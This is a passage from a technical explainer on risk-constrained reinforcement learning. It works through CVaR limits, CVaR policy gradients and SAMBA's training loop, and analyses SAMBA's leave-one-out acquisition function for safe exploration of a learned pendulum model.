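Here $(Z-\nu)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds $\nu$, or zero if it does not. The value-at-risk is a value of $\nu$ that attains the minimum.

Suppose ten equally likely trajectories have safety costs of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7. The mean is 1. At $\alpha=0.8$ the value-at-risk is 1, because eight of the ten trajectories cost 1 or less. The worst 20% are the trajectories that cost 2 and 7, so the CVaR is 4.5. The formula gives the same answer:

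| $\nu$ | Average excess over $\nu$ | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 0 | 7.0 |

For every value of $\nu$, the formula gives a result at or above the CVaR. A learner can therefore adjust $\nu$ along with its other parameters, and if the result is under the limit for at least one $\nu$, the CVaR is too.

At risk level $\alpha$, CVaR is the average over the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction of the cost distribution. In the example, CVaR equals the mean cost of 1 at $\alpha=0$ and rises to 2 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 7 at $\alpha=0.9$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, CVaR approaches the worst possible cost.

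### Limits on the mean, the probability and the CVaR

Now compare this policy with one whose trajectories always cost exactly 1.

| Limit | Costs of 0 (seven times), 1, 2 and 7 | Cost always 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at most 1 | Met (1) | Met (1) |
| At most 30% of trajectories with any cost | Met (30%) | Broken (100%) |
| CVaR at 0.8 of at most 2 | Broken (4.5) | Met (1) |

The right limit depends on the harm. If the cost measures strain on a joint, a little strain every time may be better than a rare severe overload, in which case the CVaR limit is appropriate. A limit on the probability of contact is better when any contact would break something, such as a glass vase. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, likewise recommend limits on probability when failure is clearly defined, such as a robot hitting an obstacle.

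For such all-or-nothing harms, a CVaR constraint adds nothing to a limit on the probability of harm. If the loss is 1 when a vase breaks and 0 when it stays intact, and the vase breaks with probability $p$, the CVaR at level $\alpha$ is $p/(1-\alpha)$ as long as $p$ is at most $1-\alpha$. Keeping the CVaR at level 0.8 below 0.25 is then the same as keeping $p$ below 5%.

When costs vary in size, a limit on probability can fail to reflect how large the worst costs are. If the worst of the ten trajectories had a cost of 700 instead of 7, the share with any cost would still be 30% and the value-at-risk would still be 1, but the CVaR would rise from 4.5 to 351.

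Limiting CVaR also limits the probability of a high cost. CVaR is never below value-at-risk, so if the CVaR at level 0.8 is at most $\xi$, the cost exceeds $\xi$ in at most 20% of trajectories.

Another weakness of value-at-risk is that two risks can be acceptable separately but unacceptable together. Suppose the pendulum has two independent hazards and, in 15% of trials, each adds a cost of 1. Each has a value-at-risk of 0 at $\alpha=0.8$. Together they cause some cost in about 28% of trials, so their combined value-at-risk is 1. The CVaR of each hazard is 0.75 and that of both together is 1.11, less than the sum. A risk measure is called coherent if the combined risk never exceeds the sum of the separate risks and it meets a few similar requirements. Chow and colleagues note that value-at-risk is not coherent, and Cowen-Rivers and colleagues cite CVaR's coherence as one reason for choosing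 it.

### Computing a gradient from the worst trajectories

Rockafellar and Uryasev's work became popular in finance, where an investor's choices generally do not affect the prices. A policy, however, changes which trajectories happen at all, so reinforcement learning needed a different gradient. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived one. Restated for costs, it is

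$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(L(\tau)-\nu_\alpha\big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u_t\mid x_t)\;\Big|\;L(\tau)\ge\nu_\alpha\Big],$$

where $L(\tau)$ is the safety cost of trajectory $\tau$, $\nu_\alpha$ is its value-at-risk and $\pi_\theta(u_t\mid x_t)$ is the probability density of the chosen action. The formula does not contain the dynamics, and the safety cost need not be differentiable.

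To estimate the gradient, the learner runs the policy $N$ times, sorts the costs, finds the value-at-risk and averages over the worst trajectories. With the ten costs above and $\alpha=0.8$, the trajectory with cost 7 gets a weight of $(7-1)/(0.2\times 10)=3$, the one with cost 2 gets 0.5, and the other eight get 0. A step against the gradient makes the actions in the two worst trajectories less likely.

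Subtracting $\nu_\alpha$ is essential because it accounts for the policy's effect on which trajectories make up the worst share. Without it, adding 100 to every safety cost would generally change the estimated gradient, even though it doesn't change which policy is best. Tamar and colleagues show that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large, even with unlimited samples.

The correct estimate is slightly biased because the learner estimates $\nu_\alpha$ from the same sample. This bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. Noise is a bigger problem, since only about $(1-\alpha)N$ trajectories contribute to the estimate. In one test with Tetris, Tamar and colleagues optimised the worst 1% of games with 200 games per update, so each update depended on about two games. Importance sampling, which draws bad outcomes more often and then corrects for it, more than doubled the speed of convergence.

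In the main Tetris test, the policy trained on CVaR scored somewhat lower on average but did better in its worst 5% of games. It avoided building deep wells, which earn many points when a piece fills them but raise the stack if none arrives.

Later methods also address the noise. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines an ordinary policy with an adjustable one. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) argues that this works mainly when, in most states, the cautious action is also the best on average. It also describes a method that samples dangerous scenarios more often but needs at least partial control over the environment's randomness. That control is possible in a learned model, where the software draws the random numbers, but not on a real pendulum.

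### CVaR as a constraint

Tamar and colleagues optimised CVaR itself. In *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014), Chow and Ghavamzadeh instead minimised expected cost subject to a CVaR limit, as SAMBA later did. In *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014), Prashanth did the same for tasks that end when the system reaches a target state, and proved convergence to a locally optimal policy.

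The fuller account by Chow and colleagues (2015) adjusts three things after each batch of trajectories:

- **The threshold $\nu$** rises if more than a $(1-\alpha)$ share of trajectories cost more than $\nu$, and falls if fewer do. In the ten-trajectory example, 30% cost more than 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would rise. Only 10% cost more than 3, so a threshold of 3 would fall.
- **The policy parameters $\theta$** move to reduce the task cost plus $\lambda$ times the CVaR.
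- **The multiplier $\lambda$** rises while the CVaR is over the limit and falls while it is under.

The step sizes shrink at different rates, so $\nu$ settles fastest and $\lambda$ slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that the process converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a maximum trajectory length and at least one policy strictly within the limit. They tested the method on deciding when to buy and on choosing online advertisements, not on a robot.

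### Why the past matters

A learner can reduce noise with a critic, a second learned function that predicts future cost from the current state. The learner then compares what happened after an action with the critic's prediction.

Predicting a contribution to CVaR requires the safety cost accumulated so far as well as the current state. Suppose $\nu$ is 3 and a pendulum is about to incur one more unit of safety cost. If it has accumulated none so far, its total will be 1, and the excess over $\nu$ stays at zero. If it has already accumulated 5, the excess rises from 2 to 3, even though the pendulum may have the same angle and speed in both cases.

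Chow and colleagues solve this by adding a number $s_t$ to the state. It starts at $\nu$ and changes according to

$$s_{t+1}=\frac{s_t-l(x_t,u_t)}{\gamma},$$

so it tracks how much more safety cost the trajectory can incur before it exceeds the threshold. At the end, the learner adds a cost of $\lambda(-s)^+/(1-\alpha)$. The problem is then an ordinary one with a larger state, and a critic can learn to predict its cost. The policy can also use the extra number. In general it has to, because the best action under a CVaR limit can depend on how much safety cost has already accumulated.

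Some later methods train a critic to predict the distribution of future outcomes and then choose the action with the best CVaR at each step. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization* cites counterexamples in which this approach optimizes neither the CVaR of whole trajectories nor the objective that applies CVaR afresh at every step. In practice, many methods, including SAMBA, use policies that depend only on the current state, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* cites several that performed well.

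### SAMBA's objective and training loop

SAMBA has two goals and one limit. It tries to keep the expected task cost $C(\tau)$ low and the expected exploration score $\zeta(\tau)$ high. The score adds up, over a trajectory, the value of an acquisition function that favours informative states near known data. The problem is

$$\min_\pi\; w\,\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]-(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[\zeta(\tau)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L(\tau))\le\xi,$$

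with a weight $w$ of 0.9 in the 2022 version. The learned model generates all of these trajectories. As in earlier work, SAMBA adds $\lambda(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L(\tau))-\xi)$ to the objective and adjusts $\lambda$ as it learns.

The complete method works as follows:

1. Start with a random policy and no data.
2. Run the current policy on the real system and add the new samples to the data. The pendulum task starts with 30 samples and the simulated robot arm with 1,000.
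3. Fit an exact GP with a squared exponential kernel to the changes in state.
4. Draw a batch of model trajectories. At each step, sample an action from the policy and the next state from the GP's prediction.
5. Calculate the task cost, exploration score and safety cost of each trajectory.
6. Update two critics, one for the task cost and one for the exploration score.
7. Update the policy and $\lambda$.
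8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 a set number of times, then return to step 2.

The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. SAMBA trains it with policy gradients, whereas MC-PILCO differentiates through the model. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues chose policy gradients because some of their costs are not differentiable and because differentiating through the model worked less well in their experiments.

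The basic policy update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u_t\mid x_t)\big(wA_C-(1-w)A_\zeta\big)\Big]+\lambda\nabla_\theta\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The advantage $A_C$ is the task cost that follows an action minus the critic's prediction for that state, and $A_\zeta$ is the same difference for the exploration score. If an action leads to a lower cost than the critic predicted, the update makes it more likely.

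In practice, SAMBA uses a more cautious version based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used model-free algorithm. PPO reuses each batch for several updates, which becomes unreliable once the new policy differs much from the one that produced the batch. Let $r$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. In its standard form, written for a cost advantage $A$, PPO minimises the average of

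$$\max\big(rA,\;\operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" replaces a value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. SAMBA sets $\epsilon$ to 0.2. For an action that turned out better than expected, the objective stops improving once its probability has risen by 20%, so there is no reason to raise it further on the same data. Clipping stabilises the optimisation but has no direct connection with the safety limit.

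SAMBA has no separate critic for CVaR because, as Cowen-Rivers and colleagues explain, CVaR's dependence on the past makes one difficult to estimate. They use discounted safety costs as a baseline instead, a heuristic they found effective, whereas Chow and colleagues added the running safety cost to the state. Before each policy step, they hold $\nu$ fixed, so the CVaR formula becomes an ordinary average over all trajectories. This makes it easier to use such a baseline without introducing bias.

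Noise in the CVaR gradient is less of a problem with a learned model, which can generate many trajectories. The pendulum settings are 30,000 steps per training round and at most 30 steps per trajectory, so each round contains at least 1,000 model trajectories. At $\alpha=0.8$, at least 200 of them would contribute to the gradient. Collecting that many on the real pendulum would take far longer than all of SAMBA's real trials together.

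### From a computed weight to a fixed one

The 2020 version recalculated $w$ before every policy update. Let $g_C$ be the gradient of the expected task cost and $g_E$ the gradient of the negated exploration score, so that both are gradients of something to minimise. The method chose the weight that makes the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$w^\star=\arg\min_{0\le w\le1}\big\|w\,g_C+(1-w)\,g_E\big\|^2 .$$

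A small enough step against the shortest combination of the two gradients improves both goals, unless that combination is zero. For example, if the task-cost gradient is $g_C=(3,0)$ and the exploration gradient is $g_E=(0,1)$, the formula gives $w^\star=0.1$ and a combined gradient of $(0.3,\,0.9)$. A step against this gradient improves both goals at the same rate. With a fixed weight of 0.9 on $g_C$, the combined gradient is $(2.7,\,0.1)$, and a step against it improves the task cost 81 times as fast as the exploration score.

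In the 2022 version, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues replaced this calculation with the fixed weight of 0.9, which performed well in all their experiments, and kept the calculation as an option in the appendix. The fixed weight is simpler, but it does not mean that the task gets 90% of the influence. If task costs are around 100 and exploration scores around 1, exploration has hardly any influence, and changing the units of either would change the balance. The safety limit was never part of the weight calculation. In both versions, the CVaR gradient is a separate term with its own multiplier.

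Neither version includes a proof that SAMBA converges. The proof by Chow and colleagues does not apply because the pendulum has infinitely many possible states and actions. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues leave guarantees to future work.

### Moving the limit from trajectories to time steps

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) offers one way around both the missing critic and the missing proof. An optimized certainty equivalent is a risk measure with the same kind of formula as CVaR, but other functions can replace $(Z-\nu)^+$. The paper applies it to the costs of single time steps, pooled over all trajectories, instead of to trajectory totals.

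Once $\nu$ is fixed, each time step contributes an ordinary cost of $\nu+(l-\nu)^+/(1-\alpha)$, whatever happened earlier, so algorithms such as PPO can minimise it with a standard critic. An outer loop adjusts $\nu$ and $\lambda$. Lee and colleagues prove that for a fixed $\nu$ the multiplier method recovers the constrained optimum if some policy is strictly within the limit. The result extends to the full problem if such a policy exists for every $\nu$ around the best one. They also prove that the outer loop converges to an approximately stationary point if the inner algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy each time.

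However, CVaR over steps measures a different risk from CVaR over trajectories. Suppose each of the ten trajectories in the earlier example has ten steps, and every unit of safety cost comes from a separate step. Then 10 of the 100 steps cost 1, and the CVaR at 0.8 over steps is 0.5. The policy that always costs 1 per trajectory also has 10 such steps in 100, so its CVaR is the same. A limit on CVaR over steps therefore cannot distinguish a policy that spreads safety cost evenly across trajectories from one that concentrates it in a few.

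Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation tasks, where the cost counts the time steps in which the agent breaks a rule. The table compares its results with those of unconstrained PPO, averaged over the last ten episodes.

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, Lee and colleagues | Reward, PPO | Reward, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
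| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The violations disappeared, but a policy that commits a violation in one episode out of five could still complete ten episodes without one. On the button task, the policy also lost most of its reward. Training took 5 to 10 million steps, which would be impractical on a real robot. The method can use any standard algorithm for its inner problem, so it could in principle run inside a learned model, but Lee and colleagues did not try this.

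### What SAMBA's limit covers

SAMBA's CVaR limit applies to model trajectories. If the GP underestimates how often the real pendulum swings into the forbidden band, the model's CVaR can be within the limit while the real CVaR is well above it.

The limit may not hold even in the model, because SAMBA runs its policy on the real system after a set number of updates, whether or not the multiplier has brought the CVaR below $\xi$. SAMBA therefore cannot get stuck without new data, as SafePen did in one of the junction runs, but it can run policies that its own model predicts to be dangerous.

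This is also why SAMBA needs no safe starting policy. Its first policy is random and runs before there is a model with which to enforce the limit. Even a policy that meets the limit exactly may cause violations, because the limit caps the average cost of the worst share of outcomes but does not require it to be zero.

How well the limit prevents violations depends on how the safety cost is defined. In the pendulum task, this cost is zero at 50 degrees from the middle of the forbidden band and rises linearly toward the middle. If it reaches 1 in the middle and is not discounted, a pendulum that hovers 25 degrees from the middle for ten steps accumulates a cost of 5 without a violation. One that swings straight through at 25 degrees per step incurs costs of 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, a total of 2 with one violation. A limit of 3 would therefore rule out the first policy, even though it causes no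 violation, and allow the second.

When the model is uncertain, a wide cost region makes the CVaR reflect that uncertainty clearly. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 90 degrees, at most about 4% of the predicted angles lay in the forbidden band. If the prediction is centred on the band, about 42% of the predicted angles incur some of SAMBA's safety cost.

Choosing the limit takes experimentation too. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues call it the most important setting for learning a safe policy and used random search between 0.01 and 0.05 to find it. They list training limits of 0.025 for the two pendulum tasks and about 0.017 for the robot arm, but they evaluated the finished policies with limits of 0.25 for the double pendulum and 0.75 for the arm. They do not explain how the two sets of limits are related, but if the units are the same, the training limits were about 10 and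 45 times stricter. For $\alpha$ they give only a range from 0.5 to 1, which covers anything from the worst half of trajectories to the very worst few. A user with a real machine could not just set $\xi$ to the harm they are willing to tolerate, and searching for a better value could cause the violations the limit is meant to prevent.

SAMBA also draws a fresh model error at every step, and CVaR is especially sensitive to the mistake this introduces. In the 25-step example from the previous section, the accumulated error has a CVaR of 0.7 at level 0.8 if the errors are independent, but 3.5 if the same error persists throughout.

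*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) avoids this problem. It draws a set of complete models that are plausible given the data, calculates the policy's total cost under each and takes the CVaR over the models. An error in one of these models persists for the whole calculation. The CVaR averages the costs under the models where the policy does worst, which suits a user whose main worry is a wrong model. But because each cost is itself an average over trajectories, this CVaR can miss accidents that are rare under every plausible model.

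### Enforcing a limit while the robot moves

SAMBA applies its CVaR limit only during training, so the finished network does not calculate risk when it chooses an action. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts a CVaR limit into the controller itself, for a robot that has to cross a crowd of moving obstacles.

At each time step, a neural network proposes an action, a risk level for each obstacle and an extra safety margin. A safety layer then finds the closest action that satisfies a CVaR condition. The condition uses a quantity $H$ that is positive if the robot is not approaching an obstacle too fast for its current distance. Because the obstacle's motion is uncertain, $H$ is too. If it is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over its lowest $\beta$ share must not be negative:

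$$\mu-\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta))}{\beta}\,\sigma\;\ge\;0,$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. At $\beta=0.2$, the mean must be at least 1.4 standard deviations above zero, which keeps the probability of a negative $H$ to about 8%. The condition is linear in the action, so the layer can solve the problem quickly. Wang and colleagues model each obstacle's motion as a mixture of three Gaussians, for continuing ahead or swerving to either side, and apply the condition to each one. The layer is differentiable, so the network learns its risk levels and margins together with its driving.

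With 20 obstacles, the robot reached its goal in 97.0% of 500 simulated runs and collided in 2.6%. A controller with a similar safety condition but a fixed risk level and no learned policy succeeded in 54.6%. In a separate comparison, fixing only the learned controller's risk levels raised its collision rate from 2.6% to 7.6%, and removing the safety layer raised it to 19.6%. With 30 obstacles, more than in training, the full method collided in 7.8% of runs.

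Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability of a safe run, but it is far too weak to explain these results. They allowed a total risk of 0.5 per time step. If the controller divides this equally among the three nearest obstacles, the bound for a seven-second run of 70 steps is less than one in a million. Guaranteeing 90% safety with their simpler version of the bound would require a total risk of about 0.0015 per step. In practice, the layer also relaxes its condition when no action satisfies it.

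The experiments assumed that the robot's dynamics were known, and the simulator supplied the correct distribution of obstacle motion. A robot that learned its dynamics with a GP would have to estimate the uncertainty, so errors in those estimates would affect the safety layer as they affect SAMBA's training.

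## Choosing what to explore: SAMBA's acquisition functions

SAMBA's exploration score depends on the choice of acquisition function. The usual ones favour states where the model is most uncertain. This would draw the pendulum towards the forbidden band, because a safe learner has few samples there.

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues designed two acquisition functions to avoid this. Both are high only near data the machine has already collected, on the assumption that most of those data are safe.

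### Seeking uncertainty along a trajectory

Active learning means choosing which data to collect so that a model improves quickly. A common measure of uncertainty is differential entropy, which for a GP prediction is

$$H(x_*)=\tfrac12\log\big(2\pi e\,\sigma^2(x_*)\big).$$

The entropy of a Gaussian prediction depends only on its variance. If a learner can measure anywhere in a finite set of places, always measuring where entropy is highest gains at least 63% of the information that the best choice of places would give. With a pendulum, however, the learner has to reach a chosen state through dynamics it does not yet know, and it collects data on the way.

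Buisson-Fenet, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Actively Learning Gaussian Process Dynamics*, therefore chose whole sequences of actions. Their method predicts the mean trajectory for each sequence, sums the entropies along it and picks the sequence with the highest total. They compared several versions of the method on five simulated systems. The table shows the model's final prediction error and the share of a chosen region of the state space that the system visited, for a pendulum and for a running robot with 18 state dimensions.

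| Method | Pendulum error | Pendulum coverage | Runner error | Runner coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan ahead, replan at every step | 1.4 | 46% | 4.2 | 69% |
| Plan ahead, run the whole plan, then refit | 2.5 | 37% | 4.8 | 65% |
| Pick an uncertain state, then steer to it | 5.8 | 22% | 5.1 | 57% |
| Pseudorandom switching signal | 5.7 | 22% | 5.1 | 51% |
| Look only one step ahead | 9.9 | 11% | 5.4 | 67% |

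Planning ahead helped most on the pendulum, which needs several well-timed pushes to leave the bottom. These systems had no forbidden regions. If there were a forbidden band, the methods with the best coverage would probably enter it most often.

*Active Learning of Flows from Curve Observations using Gaussian Processes* (Reichel and Hirche, 2026) refines this approach and searches for the trajectory that most reduces uncertainty about the dynamics. The planner can limit how far ahead it looks to the period in which the real trajectory is likely to stay within a set distance of the plan, instead of planning for a fixed time.

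Uncertainty about the dynamics may have nothing to do with the task. Ball, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2020), in *Ready Policy One*, used a collection of learned models and measured how much they disagreed about the *reward*. The policy maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]+\lambda\,(\text{disagreement about reward}),$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5. The method adjusts $\lambda$ between rounds, favouring values that led to data the model predicted badly. After 100,000 steps on a simulated running robot, the median best reward over ten runs was 390. It was 283 with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, and 261 for a policy that maximised predicted reward and explored only through random noise. When the method used disagreement about the next state instead, the result fell from 390 to 319.

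Ball and colleagues warn that pure novelty-seeking could be unsafe on a real robot. Their method avoids uncertain regions that don't matter for the task, but it doesn't use a safety cost. A short route to the goal through a dangerous region could therefore attract the policy if its reward is uncertain.

### The leave-one-out function

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues measure how much the GP's prediction at a state and action depends on single data points. Their main acquisition function removes data point $i$, compares the prediction without it to the prediction with all the data, and averages the difference over all $n$ points:

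$$\zeta_{\mathrm{LOO}}(x_*)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(f_*\mid D_{-i})\,\Big\|\,p(f_*\mid D)\Big).$$

Here $x_*$ stands for a state and action together, $f_*$ is the function's value there, and $D_{-i}$ is the data set without point $i$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if they are identical. For two Gaussians it has a closed form:

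$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac12\left(\frac{(\mu-\mu_{-i})^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\sigma_{-i}^2}{\sigma^2}-\log\frac{\sigma_{-i}^2}{\sigma^2}-1\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance with all the data, and $\mu_{-i}$ and $\sigma^2_{-i}$ are those without point $i$. Far from every data point, removing one hardly changes the prediction, so the score is close to zero.

Ball and colleagues also start from a KL divergence, but theirs compares the prediction after a new observation with the prediction before it. A learner can't calculate this exactly until it has made the observation, so they use the spread of the models' predictions instead. The leave-one-out score needs only data the learner already has.

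Statisticians have long used similar comparisons to find data points with too much influence. *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (2025) notes that Bayesian analysts usually summarise a data point's influence with a divergence such as KL. *Assessing the predictive influence of cases* compares time-series estimates with and without a chosen observation. *Influential Observations in Bayesian Regression Tree Models* (2022) treats a large divergence as a sign that an observation is unduly influential. SAMBA uses much the same quantity to choose where to explore, so a faulty sensor reading could raise the score around it.

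### Computing all the scores from one matrix

Calculating the score directly would mean refitting the GP $n$ times. Each refit inverts a matrix, which takes time proportional to $n^3$, so the total time would be proportional to $n^4$. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues avoid this by reusing the inverse matrix already computed for the GP.

Let $A=(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}$, and let $a_i$ be its $i$-th row and $a_{ii}$ the $i$-th entry on its diagonal. If point $i$ comes last, $A$ has the form

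$$A=\begin{pmatrix}B & b\\ b^\top & a_{ii}\end{pmatrix}.$$

By the standard formula for inverting a matrix in blocks, the inverse for the data without point $i$ is $B-bb^\top/a_{ii}$. After adding a row and a column of zeros to make the sizes match, this equals $A-a_i^\top a_i/a_{ii}$. Substituting it into the GP's prediction formulas gives

$$\mu_{-i}=\mu-\frac{(a_ik_*)(a_iy)}{a_{ii}},\qquad \sigma_{-i}^2=\sigma^2+\frac{(a_ik_*)^2}{a_{ii}},$$

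where $k_*$ holds the kernel values between $x_*$ and the data. No further inversion is necessary, and the cost falls to the order of $n^3$, the same as for fitting the GP. With 100 samples, that is a million operations instead of a hundred million, up to a constant factor. The remaining multiplications are also easier to split across processors than a matrix inversion.

If $a_ik_*=0$, removing point $i$ changes neither the mean nor the variance. Otherwise the variance increases, so the divergence is positive. The condition $a_ik_*=0$ means that the function's value at $x_*$ is uncorrelated with observation $i$ given all the other observations. The score averages the divergence over all points, so it is zero only if this condition holds for every $i$, which requires every entry of $k_*$ to be zero. With a squared exponential kernel that never happens exactly, but the score shrinks very quickly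 as $x_*$ moves away from the data.

### Entropy and leave-one-out scores in the one-point example

The GP's only observation is 1 at $x=0$, so removing it returns the prediction to the prior mean of 0 and variance of 1. The last two columns show how much information one new noisy measurement at $x_*$ would give about the whole function and about its value at 0 alone, respectively, on the same logarithmic scale as entropy.

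| Input $x_*$ | Entropy | Leave-one-out score | Information about the whole function | Information about the value at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 8.3 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.28 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 0.00005 | 1.20 | 0.000005 |

Entropy and the leave-one-out score rank the three inputs in opposite orders. Entropy ranks $x=3$ highest, where a new measurement would reveal the most about the function, while the leave-one-out score ranks repeating the measurement at $x=0$ highest.

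Cowen-Rivers and colleagues interpret the score as how much a new observation would reveal about the training outputs, meaning the function's values at the points already in the data. The last column supports this, since it has the same ranking as the score. The rankings match because correlation works in both directions, so if an old observation affects the prediction at $x_*$, a measurement at $x_*$ also gives information about the old point.

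They go further and conclude that the score measures how much the learner can learn about its current model. The fourth column does not support this. A measurement at $x=3$ would reveal almost four times as much about the function as one at 0, but nearly all of that information concerns places where the learner has no data.

Unlike entropy, the score also depends on the measured value. If the observation at 0 had been 3 instead of 1, the score there would rise from 8.3 to about 45, although a new measurement there would be no more informative.

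### Adding a second data point

A second observation shows whether the score simply favours nearness to data. All observations in this table have the value 1.

| Data | Score at 0 | Score at 1.5 | Score at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observation at 0 | 8.3 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Two observations at 0 | 0.15 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| One at 0 and one at 3 | 4.1 | 0.05 | 4.1 |

Repeating the measurement at 0 lowers the score there from 8.3 to 0.15, because each observation now makes the other largely redundant. The score therefore depends on what the learner already knows, and it would not keep leading the policy back to the same well-measured point.

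The last row is less encouraging. The score is about 75 times higher at either of the two measured points than at 1.5, which lies between them. Yet a cautious explorer might well choose 1.5 next, because the model's variance there is still 0.81 and it could learn a lot without leaving the range of its data.

The score can even be higher at a dangerous state than at a safe one. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues intended it to be high where data are dense, but in a dense cluster no single point affects the prediction much. Suppose nine observations lie at 0, which is safe, and one lies at 3, inside the forbidden band. If the nine measurements scatter by a typical amount of noise, the score is about 0.06 at 0 and 0.8 at 3, because no other observation supports the prediction at 3. A pendulum that has crossed the band only once could produce similar data, although neighbouring samples from that crossing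 would partly support one another.

### The bootstrap function and the sum over a trajectory

The second acquisition function splits the data randomly into two halves, makes a prediction from each half and measures how much the two predictions differ. It averages the KL divergence between them in both directions and repeats this over several random splits. Far from all the data, both predictions return to the same default, so this score is low there too.

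It can also miss uncertainty between data points. With one observation at 0 and one at 3, each half contains a single point. At 1.5 both halves give the same prediction, so the score is zero even though that prediction is uncertain. The score is 4.7 at both 0 and 3. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues found that the leave-one-out function led to better-behaved exploration and used it in SAMBA.

Both functions score a single state and action. SAMBA scores a trajectory with a discounted sum:

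$$\zeta(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\zeta(x_t,u_t).$$

The sum favours actions that lead to high scores later, even if their immediate score is low. However, it counts overlapping information more than once. In the one-point example, a trajectory that stays at 0 for ten steps would collect 83 without discounting, although a single new sample there would cut the score to about 0.15. SAMBA corrects this only after running the policy on the real system and refitting the GP.

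Sums of entropies have the same problem, and Buisson-Fenet and colleagues acknowledge that their sum is only an upper bound. Le and Nghiem (2021), in *A Receding Horizon Approach for Simultaneous Active Learning and Control*, computed the joint entropy of several future predictions, which accounts for the overlap between them. In simulations of a racing car, their method significantly improved the data for learning the model.

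### Maps of the pendulum's state space

To compare entropy with the leave-one-out score, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues trained GPs on 20, 40 and 100 samples from random trials with the simulated pendulum. They then mapped both quantities at 20,000 states and actions from further random trials. Entropy encouraged exploration inside the forbidden band, more so as the number of samples grew. The leave-one-out score was much more conservative and tended to guide the policy away from the band.

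More data made the entropy maps more dangerous, and the one-point example behaves the same way. With ten observations at 0 instead of one, the entropy there falls from 0.22 to −0.89 (differential entropy can be negative), while at $x=3$ it stays at 1.42. Extra data on familiar states therefore widens the gap in entropy between them and unfamiliar states.

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues drew similar maps for the double pendulum on a cart and the simulated robot arm. In the 2020 version of their paper, they say it is clear that both new functions encourage exploration of safe regions, but in the 2022 version they say only that the results suggest this for the leave-one-out function. They add in both versions that such maps can only give indications when a system has many dimensions, because each map is a flat projection of a larger space.

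The maps also do not test whether the score reflects danger. Neither the GP nor the score includes the safety cost, and the training data came from random actions chosen without any safety limit. If the score was low in the band, it was probably because the random trials produced few samples there.

### Are most of the data safe?

The method assumes that safe samples outnumber unsafe ones at every model update. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues admit that this generally does not hold for a learner that only minimises task cost. They rely on the CVaR constraint to make it hold, since a policy that satisfies the constraint should spend most of its time in safe states.

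The constraint cannot influence SAMBA's first trials, which are random. If those trials fall in a dangerous region, the leave-one-out score favours returning to it. Suppose $x=0$ in the one-point example lies inside the forbidden band and $x=3$ is safe. The score is still 8.3 at 0 and almost zero at 3. The CVaR term then has to counteract the score, using a model that has hardly any data about safe states.

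This was unlikely in several of SAMBA's tasks. For the robot arm, the simulated car and the point robot, the unsafe region was about halfway between the start and the goal, so random movements near the start would mostly produce safe data. The tests therefore give little information about machines that start close to danger, such as a robot beside a ledge.

An entropy-based rule has the opposite weakness, though if the first trials are in the dangerous region, it sends the machine away, possibly to safety. Both rules rely on assumptions about how danger relates to the amount of data, without taking account of danger itself. The leave-one-out assumption becomes more reasonable once a constraint has influenced which data are collected.

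### When caution blocks learning

In SAMBA's tasks, the robot has to go around the unsafe region to reach the goal, through states it has not visited before. The leave-one-out score barely rewards entering these states, so the task cost has to drive the policy into them. This worked in the published experiments, which gave the task a weight of 0.9. Removing the exploration score increased the safety cost during training on all five tasks.

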